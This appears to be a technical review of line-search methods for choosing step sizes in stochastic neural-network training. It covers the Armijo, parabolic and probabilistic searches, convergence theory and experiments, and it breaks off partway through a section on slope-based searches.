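Such large trial steps would often fail, so each search starts from a step that has already been cut, based on the previous search. If the last search shortened its trial step three times, the next one applies two cuts before its first check. Using one fewer cut each time lets the step size recover. In tests, the search typically needed one backtrack per step for the first 5 to 25 epochs and none after that. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, Galli and colleagues estimate that a step takes 5/3 as much computation as an SGD step in the early phase and 4/3 as much later.

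The method had higher test accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 than SGD, Adam, the stochastic Armijo search and a Polyak rule without a search, and it often reached a training loss of 10⁻⁶. It also reached a given training loss in less total time than SGD, even though SGD had shorter epochs and a learning rate from a grid search. Running the search only every second step and reusing the step size in between gave clearly worse results.

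The comparison also exposed a numerical weakness of the stochastic Armijo search. Around epoch 120 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, the mini-batch loss was so small that its stored value did not change after a step. Since the condition requires a positive decrease, every trial failed, and backtracking drove the step size below 10⁻⁷. The reset rule at most doubles the step size each epoch, so returning to 0.1 would take about 20 epochs. Using C in place of the current loss avoids this failure.

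Results on transformers were more mixed. Galli and colleagues combined the search with Adam's rescaling of the gradient and trained two small language models from scratch. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the search was as fast as Adam. On WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, it was slower and ended with a training loss about 1.5 higher. Adam used a learning rate tuned for each problem, while the search ran without a tuned learning rate.

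### Momentum and other search directions

With momentum, the parameters move along d = −g_B + βs, where s is the previous change in the parameters and β sets how much of it carries over. This direction may point uphill on the current mini-batch. For example, if g_B = (1, 0) and βs = (2, 0), then d = (1, 0). The loss rises along d from the start, so backtracking may never find an acceptable step.

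Vaswani and colleagues avoided the problem by running the search along −g_B and adding the momentum term afterwards. With β = 0.6, this method always beat Adam and constant-rate SGD on their deep networks, but they proved nothing about it. A similar method using Nesterov momentum was unstable and diverged.

Lapucci and Pucci (2025), in *Convergence Conditions for Stochastic Line Search Based Optimization of Over-parametrized Models*, search along d itself and give two conditions that a training program can check at every step:

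‖d‖ ≤ p·‖g_B‖ and d·g_B ≤ −q·‖g_B‖²,

with fixed positive p and q. The direction must not be too long, and it must point downhill on the current mini-batch by a minimum amount. If either condition fails, the program drops the momentum for that step and uses −g_B. The conditions guarantee a smallest accepted step size and a largest number of backtracks, by the same argument as for the plain gradient.

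The proof that the whole run converges also assumes interpolation, a limit on how much d can vary relative to the gradient from one mini-batch to the next, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇L(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(x) − L*), where L* is the lowest full-batch loss. Under these assumptions, the expected gap between L(x) and L* shrinks geometrically. The inequality seems to suit neural networks, since other researchers have proved a local version of it for very wide ones.

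The constants greatly limit where the result applies. For the plain gradient direction, the theorem's conditions imply that the gap shrinks only if ρK_max < 4μ, where ρ ≥ 1 is the strong growth constant. Galli and colleagues state a similar requirement in their theorem for this class, where c must lie between K_max/(4μ) and 1. On a quadratic loss, μ is the smallest nonzero curvature, so the largest curvature of any mini-batch must be less than four times that. In real networks, curvatures differ by orders of magnitude between directions. The theorems for convex losses have no such restriction.

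Zhang, Shi and Gu (2026), in *Stochastic Heavy Ball with Polyak Step Size and Armijo Line Search*, allow any constant momentum parameter β below 1 for convex losses, but they take much shorter steps than the search tests. The search checks the Armijo condition at a step size α, and the update then uses only α(1 − √β)²/2. At β = 0.9, a common choice, that is 0.13% of the tested step size. Momentum carries each gradient into later steps, which multiplies its total effect by about ten, but this still amounts to only about 1.3% of the tested step size.

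### Convergence without interpolation

The theory of Zhang and colleagues also covers problems without interpolation, and it uses σ² to measure how badly the condition fails. σ² is the average, over examples, of the gap between an example's loss at the full-batch optimum and the lowest loss that example can reach on its own. Interpolation means σ² = 0. In the two-example model, each loss is ½ at the full-batch optimum, x = 0, and could be 0, so σ² = ½.

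For strongly convex losses, the parameters approach the optimum geometrically until they reach a neighborhood whose size is proportional to σ², and then stay around it. The same happens in the two-example model. Without momentum and with c = ½, a cap of ½ on the actual step makes every step ½, and the mean squared distance from 0 settles at ⅓, below the theorem's bound of about 1.1 for cuts of 10%.

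To reach the optimum, Zhang and colleagues shrink the largest allowed step size toward zero and multiply the step size found by each search by another factor, which may also shrink. In tests on regression problems with 20 parameters and 512 examples, the search with a fixed cap stalled near the optimum, while the version with shrinking steps kept improving. Their proof also requires the momentum parameters to have a finite sum over an infinite run, which rules out the usual constant 0.9. Someone also has to choose a schedule for shrinking the cap, and the line search was supposed to make schedules unnecessary.

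A larger mini-batch can also substitute for interpolation. Wang, Shanbhag and Xie (2026), in *A Stochastic LineseArch Method (SLAM) for Minimizing Expectation Residuals*, assume that the full-batch gradient and the variance of the sampled gradient stay bounded. Their search keeps one mini-batch per step and periodically resets the trial step size to its maximum. To bring the average gradient norm down to ε on a nonconvex loss, it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps with about 1/ε² examples in each, so 1/ε⁴ examples in total. Under the strong growth condition, the search of Vaswani and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε² examples in total. For ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, SLAM needs 100 million examples and the search of Vaswani and colleagues needs 10,000. However, Wang and colleagues believe that strong growth and interpolation hold for some learning problems and rarely elsewhere.

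Where interpolation does hold, the guarantees have become stronger. The earlier theorems describe the average over many runs, but a practitioner usually does only one. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (Galli, Parletta and Paudice, 2026) proves that, for convex losses, a single run with the stochastic Armijo search and c above ½ also reaches the 1/T rate with high probability. The bound includes an extra term that grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. At δ = 1% that term is about 6, whereas a standard conversion from the average result would multiply the whole bound by 100.

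### Do large models interpolate?

Training losses near 10⁻⁶ on small image datasets are direct evidence that large classifiers almost interpolate the training data, but pretraining a language model is a different situation.

Text is not fully predictable. Suppose half of the training passages that begin "the coin came up" continue with "heads" and half with "tails". A model could reach zero loss on either kind of passage by giving its continuation a probability of 1, but it can't do that for both. As in the model with two examples, the best it can do is compromise, giving each continuation a probability of ½, which makes the loss ln 2, about 0.69, on every passage.

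In principle, a model could still memorize a finite training set if every passage had a distinct beginning, but pretraining sets are too large for that. A model that interpolated would contain the whole training text, since anyone could regenerate it from the parameters and the first words of each passage. Pretraining losses usually stay around 2 nats per token, which means that even a strong model cannot predict almost 3 bits of each token. The largest version of Llama 1 has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so at 16 bits per parameter it has only about 0.74 bits of storage per token.

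When the model sees most text only once, training in effect minimizes the average loss over all such text, including text the model has not seen. Interpolation would then require a single parameter setting that minimizes the loss on nearly every possible passage. A model with billions of parameters could fit any single mini-batch almost perfectly, so the lowest possible loss on each mini-batch alone is close to zero. The σ² of Zhang and colleagues is therefore roughly the minimum of the average loss, which is large.

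A model will never interpolate its pretraining data, which rules out the convergence guarantees that depend on interpolation. A search on one mini-batch may still choose good steps if the sampling noise is small compared with the gradient. Pretraining uses enormous mini-batches, which reduce the noise, so early in a run the mini-batch curve could be close to the full-batch curve. The risk of bad steps grows later, as the gradient shrinks. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small dataset, often in several passes, is closer to the image experiments. So are the two small transformers that Galli, Rauhut and Schmidt trained, because their datasets are tiny by the standards of pretraining.

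## Can a search estimate the full-batch curve from several mini-batches?

At least for image classifiers, a few hundred mini-batch losses are enough to locate the minimum of the full-batch loss along a line fairly accurately. That takes too much computation to repeat at every update, so the methods that do it reuse one step size for hundreds of updates. Some older methods enlarge the mini-batch as training proceeds, until the mini-batch loss is close to the full-batch loss.

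### What it takes to reduce the noise

Both approaches rely on averaging. If the losses on individual examples have standard deviation s, the average over |B| independent examples has standard deviation s/√|B|, so halving the noise takes four times as many examples. If the noise is 0.1 for a mini-batch of 128, as assumed earlier, reducing it to 0.05 takes 512 examples and reducing it to 0.01 takes 12,800.

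Drawing examples without repeats reduces the noise noticeably once the sample is a sizeable part of the training set, but hardly matters for a mini-batch of 128. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it cuts the number of images needed to reach a noise of 0.01 from 12,800 to about 10,200.

### Growing the mini-batch

Friedlander and Schmidt (2011), in *Hybrid Deterministic-Stochastic Methods for Data Fitting*, worked out how fast the sampling error must shrink. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction, and that its curvature is at most K. For a step size of 1/K and a gradient with sampling error e, they prove

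L(x⁺) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/K)·(L(x) − L*) + ‖e‖²/(2K),

where x⁺ is the point after the step and L* is the lowest loss. The first term shrinks the gap by a fixed factor at every step, and the second is what the sampling error can add back. If the mini-batch stays the same size, the second term generally doesn't vanish, and the loss can level off above the minimum. If the mini-batch grows fast enough for ‖e‖² to shrink geometrically, the gap shrinks geometrically too.

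Their program starts with one example and enlarges the sample by 10% plus one example at each update. It runs an Armijo search on the current sample. Early in training, this search may accept steps that raise the full-batch loss. Once the sample includes every example, it becomes a full-batch line search with the classical guarantees. In a test on 92,189 emails, a linear spam classifier trained this way improved as quickly at first as with single-example SGD, then kept improving steadily, as with full-batch training.

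This growth rule would use too much data per update for a neural network. On CIFAR-10, the sample would grow to all 50,000 images after 85 updates, which would take nearly eleven passes through the data. SGD with mini-batches of 128 makes about 4,100 updates in the same number of passes.

### Testing whether the sample is too small

A program can also enlarge the mini-batch only when the gradient is too noisy. Richard Byrd and colleagues did this in 2012 with the norm test, which compares the sampling error of the mini-batch gradient g_B with the full-batch gradient g:

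E‖g_B − g‖² ≤ θ²‖g‖².

If the inequality fails, the program enlarges the mini-batch. The left side of the inequality is the variance V from the section on sampling, where the mini-batch that set the direction overstated the slope by a factor of 1 + V/‖g‖² on average. The norm test therefore limits that factor to 1 + θ². In that section's table, ‖g‖² was 1 and V was 3 for 128 examples. With θ = 0.5, V can be at most 0.25, which requires 1,536 examples.

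The program doesn't have g, so it estimates both sides of the test from the mini-batch. It estimates V from the spread of the per-example gradients and uses ‖g_B‖² in place of ‖g‖². But ‖g_B‖² is larger than ‖g‖² by V on average, which makes the test too lenient. With θ = 0.9, the program in the example would compare 3 with about 0.81 · 4 = 3.24. The mini-batch of 128 would typically pass, although an exact line search on it takes a step four times too long.

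Near a minimum, the norm test has the opposite problem. If the gradient norm falls tenfold and the spread of the per-example gradients stays the same, the mini-batch must grow a hundredfold. As *Constrained and Composite Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Methods* (2020) puts it, the norm test has optimal theoretical convergence rates but is too demanding in sample size. Bollapragada, Byrd and Nocedal (2017), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Stochastic Optimization*, therefore proposed the inner product test:

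E(g_B·g − ‖g‖²)² ≤ θ²‖g‖⁴.

Along the search direction −g_B, the full-batch slope is −g_B·g, which averages −‖g‖². The inner product test limits the slope's standard deviation to θ‖g‖². If the slope is normally distributed and θ = 0.7, at most 8% of search directions point uphill on the full-batch loss. Sampling errors perpendicular to g don't affect the test, so it needs fewer examples than the norm test.

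However, a line search on the mini-batch loss is sensitive to those perpendicular errors. The two mini-batches in the earlier training set had gradients (1, √3) and (1, −√3), with g = (1, 0). Both have g_B·g = 1 = ‖g‖², so they pass the first test for any θ, yet an exact search on either one goes four times too far. Bollapragada and colleagues add a second test that limits the perpendicular error to ν times the gradient norm. Franchini, Porta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning rate selection in stochastic gradient methods based on line search strategies*, used θ = 0.7 and ν = 5.84, which allow the mini-batch slope to be up to 1 + θ² + ν² ≈ 36 times too steep on average. The two tests can therefore ensure a good search direction even when the minimum of the mini-batch loss is in the wrong place.

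### A preset increase with a line search

Franchini and colleagues initially used a different test in their method. At update k, the estimated V must be below a limit ε_k, and the limits shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Like the norm test, this test needs a separate gradient for each example, but ordinary training programs compute only the average. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, storing 128 separate gradients takes about 5.7 GB.

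A later version does not need the measurement. If the variance of a single example's gradient is at most C, then V is at most C/|B|, and a mini-batch of at least C/ε_k examples is large enough. Franchini, Porta and colleagues (2024), in *A stochastic gradient method with variance control and variable learning rate*, set C = 10 and ε_k = 0.9995ᵏ and change the mini-batch size only between epochs, so they can calculate the whole schedule before training and check that the largest mini-batch fits on the GPU. On CIFAR-10, the size stays at 64 images for four epochs and then grows by roughly 25 images per epoch. C = 10 is an assumption, so the schedule does not guarantee that the noise is below the limits.

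An Armijo search chooses the step size on the current mini-batch at each update. The proof that the gradient converges to zero does not assume interpolation or strong growth, but it requires the maximum step size to be below 2/K, and K is unknown for a real network.

Franchini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalization for about 4,200 seconds per run on a laptop GPU.

| Method | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
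|---|---|---|
| SGD, best learning rate and mini-batch size tried | 78.56% | 48.32% |
| Armijo search with a fixed mini-batch of 32 | 70.28% | 42.89% |
| Armijo search with a growing mini-batch | 75.68% to 79.18% (six settings) | 47.18% |

Finding the best SGD settings on CIFAR-10 took more than three days of computing, so matching their accuracy with almost any setting of the search is useful. The comparison with the fixed mini-batch is harder to interpret because the growing version also halves the step size after a failed trial, instead of cutting it by 10%, and compares the trial loss with the largest of the last two mini-batch losses (the last six in one setting). All these accuracies are far below the 95% that a fully trained ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10.

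### Fitting a curve to 500 losses

Instead of enlarging every mini-batch, a program can spend many mini-batches on one line. Mutschler and Zell do this in their 2020 method, ELF (Empirical Loss Fitting). The search direction is the negative gradient of one mini-batch, scaled to length 1. The search then runs as follows:

1. Pick 100 step sizes at random from an interval and compute the loss at each one on a new mini-batch.
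2. Fit polynomials of increasing degree to the losses. For each degree, fit on four fifths of the points, measure the error on the rest, and rotate until every fifth has served as the test.
3. When the test error starts to rise, go back one degree and refit the polynomial to all the points.
4. Find the polynomial's minimum nearest to the starting point, choose a new interval around it, and return to the first step.

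After five rounds, the search has used about 500 losses. It uses dynamic sampling, which made golden-section search unreliable, but it fits all the values together and never permanently discards part of the interval.

Fitting a curve to mini-batch losses can locate the minimum far more accurately than golden-section search. Suppose the full-batch loss along the line is ½(α − 1)², the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the search fits a parabola to 500 losses spread evenly over [0, 2]. The estimated minimum then has a standard error of about 0.008. Golden-section search would need millions of evaluations to get that close. The fit does better because it also uses points far from the minimum, where the loss changes quickly, and because it assumes a simple shape for the curve. If the real curve had a narrow second dip, the parabola would smooth it out.

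ELF measures the losses on held-out validation images. This avoids the slope error from the mini-batch that set the direction, because that mini-batch is not used in the fit. But the fitted curve then estimates the validation loss, which can differ from the full-batch training loss once the network starts to memorize its training images.

Each search takes about as much computation as 250 ordinary updates, and ELF averages the results of three consecutive lines. It then trains with the resulting step size. About every 150 updates, it compares the actual improvement in the training loss with the improvement the fit predicted, and searches again if the actual improvement is far too small. At the start of training, ELF runs a short grid search for the largest step size that still trains the network, which lowers the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum. Depending on the network and dataset,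 ELF used between 1% and 75% of its training steps to measure lines, where a step means loading one mini-batch. Total training time was still slightly shorter than for SGD and Adam, since measuring a loss needs no backward pass.

On a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, ELF reached 90.0% test accuracy, compared with 87.5% for Mahsereci and Hennig's probabilistic line search and 87.2% for Kafka and Wilke's gradient-only search. Across several image datasets and networks, ELF was competitive with SGD and Adam with hand-made learning-rate schedules. It beat both on MobileNetV2 but was less reliable on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

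### One parabola for a thousand updates

The later method needs much less data per search. Mutschler, Laube and Zell (2021), in *Using a One Dimensional Parabolic Model of the Full-Batch Loss*, assume that the curve is a parabola, which takes only three loss values to determine. They compute the loss at distances 0, 0.0001 and 0.01 along the search direction, using 1,280 images (ten mini-batches of 128). All three values must come from the same images, because with separate samples the noise would be hundreds of times larger than the change in loss over a distance of 0.0001.

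Mutschler and Zell's parabolic search on one mini-batch uses a similar formula, but averaging over ten mini-batches cuts the sampling error by a factor of about 3.2. If the parabola has its minimum at distance α_min, the new learning rate is

λ = 1.8·α_min/‖g_B‖.

The factor 1.8 is meant to make the step overshoot the minimum, which gave higher accuracy in most tests. The program uses this learning rate for 1,000 SGD updates before measuring again. A second variant reuses the distance 1.8·α_min instead, so every step has the same length whatever the gradient norm.

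Measuring a parabola takes 30 forward passes, about 1.5% of the computation in 1,000 updates, but training took up to 19.6% longer than with SGD. Mutschler and colleagues note that their code was less optimized for the GPU than the SGD code. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with three networks each, both variants generally beat the probabilistic search, the gradient-only search and the parabolic search on one mini-batch. The constant-length variant performed about as well as SGD with momentum and a hand-designed learning rate schedule. Mutschler and colleagues tuned every method once, on a ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, and reused those settings in all other experiments.

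The method still needs a schedule, but it doubles the mini-batch size halfway through training and again after three quarters instead of decreasing the learning rate at preset times. With mini-batches of 8, the parabolic search on one mini-batch failed to train. The new method still worked because it averaged the gradients of 16 mini-batches at first, restoring the original size of 128. Any of the other searches could also average gradients over several mini-batches.

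### When a reused step size goes wrong

Reuse assumes that the next thousand lines resemble the one that the program measured. On one line, let k be the curvature of the full-batch loss along the search direction, scaled to length 1. Let r be the factor by which the slope of the mini-batch that set the direction exceeds the full-batch slope. The full-batch slope is then ‖g_B‖/r in size, so the minimum is at ‖g_B‖/(r·k), and the learning rate that lands on it is

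λ = 1/(r·k).

A measured learning rate therefore stays correct as long as the product r·k stays the same. On Mutschler and Zell's ResNet-20, this product probably changed little over most of training, since a fixed learning rate stayed close to the minimum on nearly every line. The curvature fell, but the gradient noise that raises r probably grew and offset the fall.

Overshooting by a factor of 1.8 leaves little room for error, because on a parabola a step of more than twice the distance to the minimum raises the loss. If the product r·k rises by more than about 11% after the measurement, the reused learning rate increases the full-batch loss. If r·k falls, the steps are only shorter than intended. Mutschler and colleagues still got good results when they deliberately overshot by more than a factor of two, so occasional increases in the loss do not ruin training. However, accuracy fell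 when they reused a learning rate for more than 1,000 updates or measured it on fewer than 640 images.

Mutschler and Zell found that the position of the minimum varied more from line to line late in training, so the later method enlarges the mini-batch at that stage. A larger mini-batch lowers r and makes it more consistent.

On some problems, the loss may not have a similar shape along successive lines. ELF spent up to 75% of its steps on measurement, which suggests that on some networks a step size stopped working soon after the search. Mutschler and colleagues also report that their parabola tends to fail on object detection and segmentation, where the training loss is a sum of different losses from separate parts of the network. Neither method was tested on language models, whose curvature may change at a different rate.

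## Can a search treat loss values as noisy measurements?

A line search can treat each mini-batch loss as a measurement with a known error, and keep every measurement instead of discarding parts of the interval. Mahsereci and Hennig's probabilistic line search, first published in 2015 and extended in 2017, does this with one or two evaluations per step. On small networks, it made the result almost independent of the starting learning rate. It has no known convergence rate, and there is less evidence from larger networks, where the results are less favorable.

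Golden-section search fails on noisy losses because it makes yes-or-no decisions. To avoid this, Mahsereci and Hennig keep the fitted curve, trial points and Wolfe conditions of a classical line search but replace every yes-or-no decision with a probability.

### A curve whose slope wanders at random

The fitted curve is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The kernel function k(t, t′) sets the covariance between the values at step sizes t and t′, and so determines which curves are probable before any measurement. Each measurement then shifts the probability toward curves that pass near it, giving a best estimate (the mean) and a standard deviation at every step size.

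Mahsereci and Hennig use the integrated Wiener process. A Wiener process is a random walk in continuous time. Here the slope of the loss performs the random walk, and the loss is the integral of the slope. With s = t + τ and s′ = t′ + τ, the kernel is

k(t, t′) = θ²·[min(s, s′)³/3 + |t − t′|·min(s, s′)²/2].

The constant θ sets how quickly the slope can change. Over a distance h, the change has variance θ²h. The shift τ, set to 10, leaves the starting loss and slope almost unconstrained.

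For a fixed t′, this kernel is a cubic polynomial in t to the left of t′ and a straight line to the right. The mean of the fitted process is a weighted sum of such pieces and their derivatives, so it is a cubic between each pair of neighboring measurements. A cubic has at most one local minimum, which can be found by solving a quadratic equation. The search can therefore list every local minimum of its estimate exactly, without running another optimizer, and it keeps them all as candidates. With more common kernels, it could only approximate the minima. If the measurements have no noise, the mean is the same cubic interpolation that classical searches use.

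### One search from start to finish

The program first rescales the problem so that θ can always be 1. It subtracts the starting loss, divides by the size of the starting slope, and measures distance in units of the first trial step. In these units the curve f(t) starts at 0 with slope −1, and the first trial is at t = 1. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a new mini-batch and compute its loss and directional derivative at the trial point.
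2. Update the Gaussian process with both numbers.
3. Compute, for every point evaluated so far, the probability that it meets the Wolfe conditions. If that probability exceeds 0.3 anywhere, accept the point and stop.
4. Otherwise list the candidates: all local minima of the mean, plus one point beyond the longest step tried.
5. Choose the candidate with the largest product of expected improvement and Wolfe probability, and return to step 1.

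The third step works because both Wolfe conditions are linear in the unknown values. They say that

a = f(0) + c₁·t·f′(0) − f(t) and b = f′(t) − c₂·f′(0)

are both at least zero. Sums of jointly normal variables are normal, so a and b have a two-dimensional normal distribution, and the Wolfe probability is the share of it where both are positive. Mahsereci and Hennig set c₁ = 0.05 and c₂ = 0.5, and they also put an upper limit on b to rule out steeply rising points, as the strong conditions do.

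Expected improvement comes from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for minimizing functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. It is the average amount by which the loss at a candidate would fall below η, the lowest estimated loss so far. If the estimate there has mean μ and standard deviation v, and z = (η − μ)/v, then

EI = (η − μ)·Φ(z) + v·φ(z),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A candidate scores well if its estimated loss is low or very uncertain.

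If no point qualifies within a fixed number of evaluations, the search stops and returns the point with the lowest estimated loss. If the updated estimate shows the loss rising from the start, with no minimum before the next measured point, the search takes only a tiny step. The next search first tries a step 1.3 times as long as the one just accepted.

### One update with numbers

Take the parabola F(α) = ½(α − 1)² again, and suppose the first trial is α = 2, where the loss equals its starting value. In the search's units the curve is f(t) = t² − t, with its minimum at t = 0.5. Suppose the noise in these units has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the loss and 0.3 for the slope, and the starting measurements happen to be exact. At t = 1, a new mini-batch gives the correct slope of 1 but a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.

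| Quantity | Measured | Estimate after the update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Slope at the start | −1 | −0.79 | 0.26 |
| Loss at the trial point | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.10 |
| Slope at the trial point | 1 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

The estimated slopes are less extreme than the measured ones. A slope change of 2 over one unit of distance is two standard deviations under the kernel, so the update treats part of the change as noise.

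For the trial point, a has a mean of −0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the Armijo condition holds with a probability of 16%. Including the limits on b lowers the Wolfe probability to about 10%, so the search rejects the point. It then has two candidates.

| Candidate | Estimated loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Wolfe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.43, the minimum of the mean | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
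| t = 2, the longer step | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.02 | below 0.06 |

The first is better by a factor of more than a hundred, so the next evaluation is at t = 0.43, or α = 0.87, where the true loss is 0.009.

Classical cubic interpolation through the same four numbers would have chosen α = 0.85, so the noise model hardly changes this choice. The noise model matters more when the search decides whether to stop. Suppose the first trial is α = 1, the exact minimum, with the same noise. An unlucky mini-batch gives a loss of 0.1 and a slope of −0.55, when both are really 0. The exact curvature condition requires a slope of at least −0.5, so a classical search would reject this step. The Wolfe probability is 42%, so the probabilistic search accepts it. With this loss, it would continue only if the measured slope were below about −0.68.

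With a threshold of 0.3, no point can qualify when noise makes the measurements completely uninformative, because the Wolfe probability under the strong conditions is then always below 0.25. The search then uses up its evaluations and returns the point with the lowest estimated loss.

### What replaces unimodality

Unlike golden-section search, the probabilistic search never discards a region. Its estimate may have several minima, all of which remain candidates, and a later measurement can make an earlier point acceptable. It looks for a point that probably meets the Wolfe conditions, which don't require unimodality, rather than for the lowest point on the line.

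The search works only if its statistical model is roughly right. The full-batch loss along the line must have a continuous slope that changes at about the rate θ implies. A real dip much narrower than the first trial step would look like noise. The measurement errors must be normally distributed and independent between evaluations, and independence requires dynamic sampling.

The starting slope violates the model's assumptions in every search. It comes from the mini-batch that set the search direction, so it is too steep on average. Mahsereci and Hennig acknowledge and accept this bias, because using a separate mini-batch for the direction would double the computation. The bias can make steps too short here, whereas in static sampling it made them too long. If the measured starting slope is more than twice as steep as the true slope, a fresh mini-batch typically gives a slope less than half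 as steep as the measured one, even at a step size of zero. The curvature condition with c₂ = 0.5 then does little to exclude tiny steps. To compensate, the step size grows by a factor of 1.3 between searches until a trial fails. At that rate, a step size that is ten times too small recovers in nine searches.

### Estimating the noise

The search needs the noise levels as inputs, and it estimates them from the spread within the mini-batch. For the loss, the estimate is

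σ² = (mean of the squared losses − square of the mean loss)/(|B| − 1).

For the slope, the program computes the same kind of variance for each entry of the gradient, multiplies it by the square of the corresponding entry of d, and adds up the results.

This sum ignores correlations between parameters. If two parameters always had identical errors and d = (1, 1), the true variance of the slope would be twice the estimate. Mahsereci and Hennig derive a version that includes the correlations, but it requires each example's directional derivative and knowledge of the next search direction, so they didn't use it. The estimate is also rough for small mini-batches. With 10 normally distributed values, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%.

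Estimating the noise added about 1% to the computation on their small networks. In general, they calculate that it could increase the time per evaluation by 25% if forward and backward passes take equally long. The original version averaged about 1.4 evaluations per search, each including a gradient. In the units used earlier for CIFAR-10, that is 2.8 per step, or 3.5 if estimating the noise adds 25%, compared with 2 for plain SGD and about 3 for the stochastic Armijo search. A search that accepts its first trial needs no more gradients than SGD, because the gradient at the accepted point also serves as the next search direction.

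Storing the variances takes one extra number per parameter, comparable to Adam, so memory is not a serious obstacle. The amount of computation for the Gaussian process doesn't depend on the size of the network, but Mahsereci and Hennig measured about 48 milliseconds per search with unoptimized code in 2015, which would add about 1.6 hours to a CIFAR-10 run of 117,000 steps.

### Experiments on small networks

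The 2015 experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on MNIST and on a 10,000-image subset of CIFAR-10. Mini-batches had 10 examples, and the starting learning rates spanned five orders of magnitude, with 20 random restarts each. After 10 epochs, the search reached nearly the same test error from every starting rate. The best constant rate for SGD did only slightly better. A different constant rate looked best after the first 1,000 steps, so a short tuning experiment would have picked a worse rate. Between 80% and 90% of searches accepted their first trial.

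In their extended study, Mahsereci and Hennig added a network with three hidden layers and logistic regression on three further datasets, the largest with 400,000 training examples. They compared the search with 3,480 runs of SGD at fixed learning rates.

| Model | Data | Mini-batch sizes | Starting learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 800 units | MNIST, CIFAR-10 subset | 10 to 1,000 | 0.00001 to 0.5 |
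| Three hidden layers | MNIST, CIFAR-10 subset | 10 to 1,000 | 0.00001 to 4 |
| Logistic regression | tumor data, handwritten digits, synthetic data | 10 to 400 or 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 100 |

Every method got the same number of mini-batch evaluations, which is fairer than the same number of steps because the search uses more than one evaluation per step. The search generally performed nearly as well as the best fixed learning rate and sometimes better. On MNIST with three hidden layers, every run with mini-batches of 100 or more reached the same best test error, whatever its starting rate. The chosen step sizes first grew and then shrank, and they were larger with larger mini-batches.

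With mini-batches of 10, the search became unstable on the three-layer network, possibly because the noise estimates were too inaccurate. Its training error also often stopped improving earlier than SGD's, especially with small mini-batches, though this did not hurt test error. Mahsereci and Hennig suggest that the search can no longer identify downhill steps close to a minimum.

They also ran 4,950 training runs to test the built-in constants, and most settings worked about equally well. Without the growth factor of 1.3, a loose curvature condition made the search unstable. Requiring 99% certainty instead of 30% raised the average to 7 evaluations per search without making training fail. Choosing candidates by expected improvement alone, or by Wolfe probability alone, gave the same results as using their product. This suggests the rule for choosing candidates matters little, probably because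 most searches end after one evaluation and never use it.

The baseline was SGD without momentum at a constant learning rate, which is weak by current standards. They kept the rate constant because the one decay schedule they tried did much worse. All the networks were small and fully connected, so the experiments show that the search can find a good learning rate for such networks, but not that it performs as well as a well-tuned training recipe.

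### Later tests and missing guarantees

Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the probabilistic search's convergence rate was unknown, and that their own Armijo search was simpler to implement and more robust. Their evidence comes from four kernel classification tasks, where the probabilistic search converged slowly. Their plots should have favored it, because they counted only accepted steps and some steps used several mini-batches. They also note that it accepted the initial step size at most iterations, but that alone doesn't explain the slow progress, because it also did so in the successful experiments of 2015.

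They didn't run it on deep networks, calling it impractical there because it needs the second moments of the gradients and a Gaussian process update at every evaluation. Mutschler and Zell did run it on a ResNet-32, where it was less accurate than their own search. Results on the three-layer network also depend on how its weights are initialized. When Kafka and Wilke reran the original code to compare it with their gradient-only search, they could not get that network to converge from normally distributed initial weights until they reduced the variance of those weights.

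Mahsereci and Hennig pointed out that the method inherits SGD's classical convergence guarantee if the step size at the i-th search has an upper limit, and these limits have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The limits can be very loose. For example, 10⁶/i qualifies, and it still allows a step size of 8.5 after 117,000 steps. A limit that loose would rarely affect a real run, so the guarantee is almost no help in predicting how the search behaves during training.

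*Learning-Rate-Free Learning* (McGuinness, 2023) re-examined the method alongside D-Adaptation, a newer way to avoid choosing a learning rate. D-Adaptation uses the result that, for convex losses, the best step size is proportional to the distance between the starting parameters and the solution. That distance is unknown, so the program computes a lower bound on it from the gradients seen so far and raises the step size as the bound grows. It needs no trial evaluations, but it never checks a step before taking it. McGuinness proposes starting each probabilistic search from D-Adaptation's step size and using the distance bound to limit how far the search extrapolates. The report contains no experiments, and McGuinness expects the combination to need more work before it is practical.

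Part of the idea is useful even without noise. In *Information Preserving Line Search via Bayesian Optimization*, Labryga, Prusina and Laue (2025) apply it to exact function values, using a different kernel and keeping every evaluation. They prove that their search converges, and it outperformed standard line searches on a set of difficult test problems. When the Gaussian process fails to find an acceptable step, their method still shrinks the interval by classical rules. Shrinking it this way is safe with exact values, but with mini-batch losses it would bring back the problem that Mahsereci and Hennig set out to solve.

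## Can the sign of the slope locate the minimum?

With mini-batches of about 100 examples or more, the sign of the slope usually locates the minimum well enough to train a small network. On the Glass1 data, for example, the sampled slope turned from negative to positive only near the full-batch minimum, while the sampled loss had false minima scattered along the line. Researchers at the University of Pretoria have built several line searches that use slopes instead of loss values. Their convergence proofs, however, assume that the sign changes form a single cluster, which is a unimodality assumption about the slope.

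### Why slopes survive dynamic sampling

A mini-batch that happens to contain many hard examples has a higher loss than average at every point on the line. To a first approximation, its loss differs from the full-batch loss by a constant and a tilt:

F_B(α) ≈ F(α) + o_B + s_B·α.

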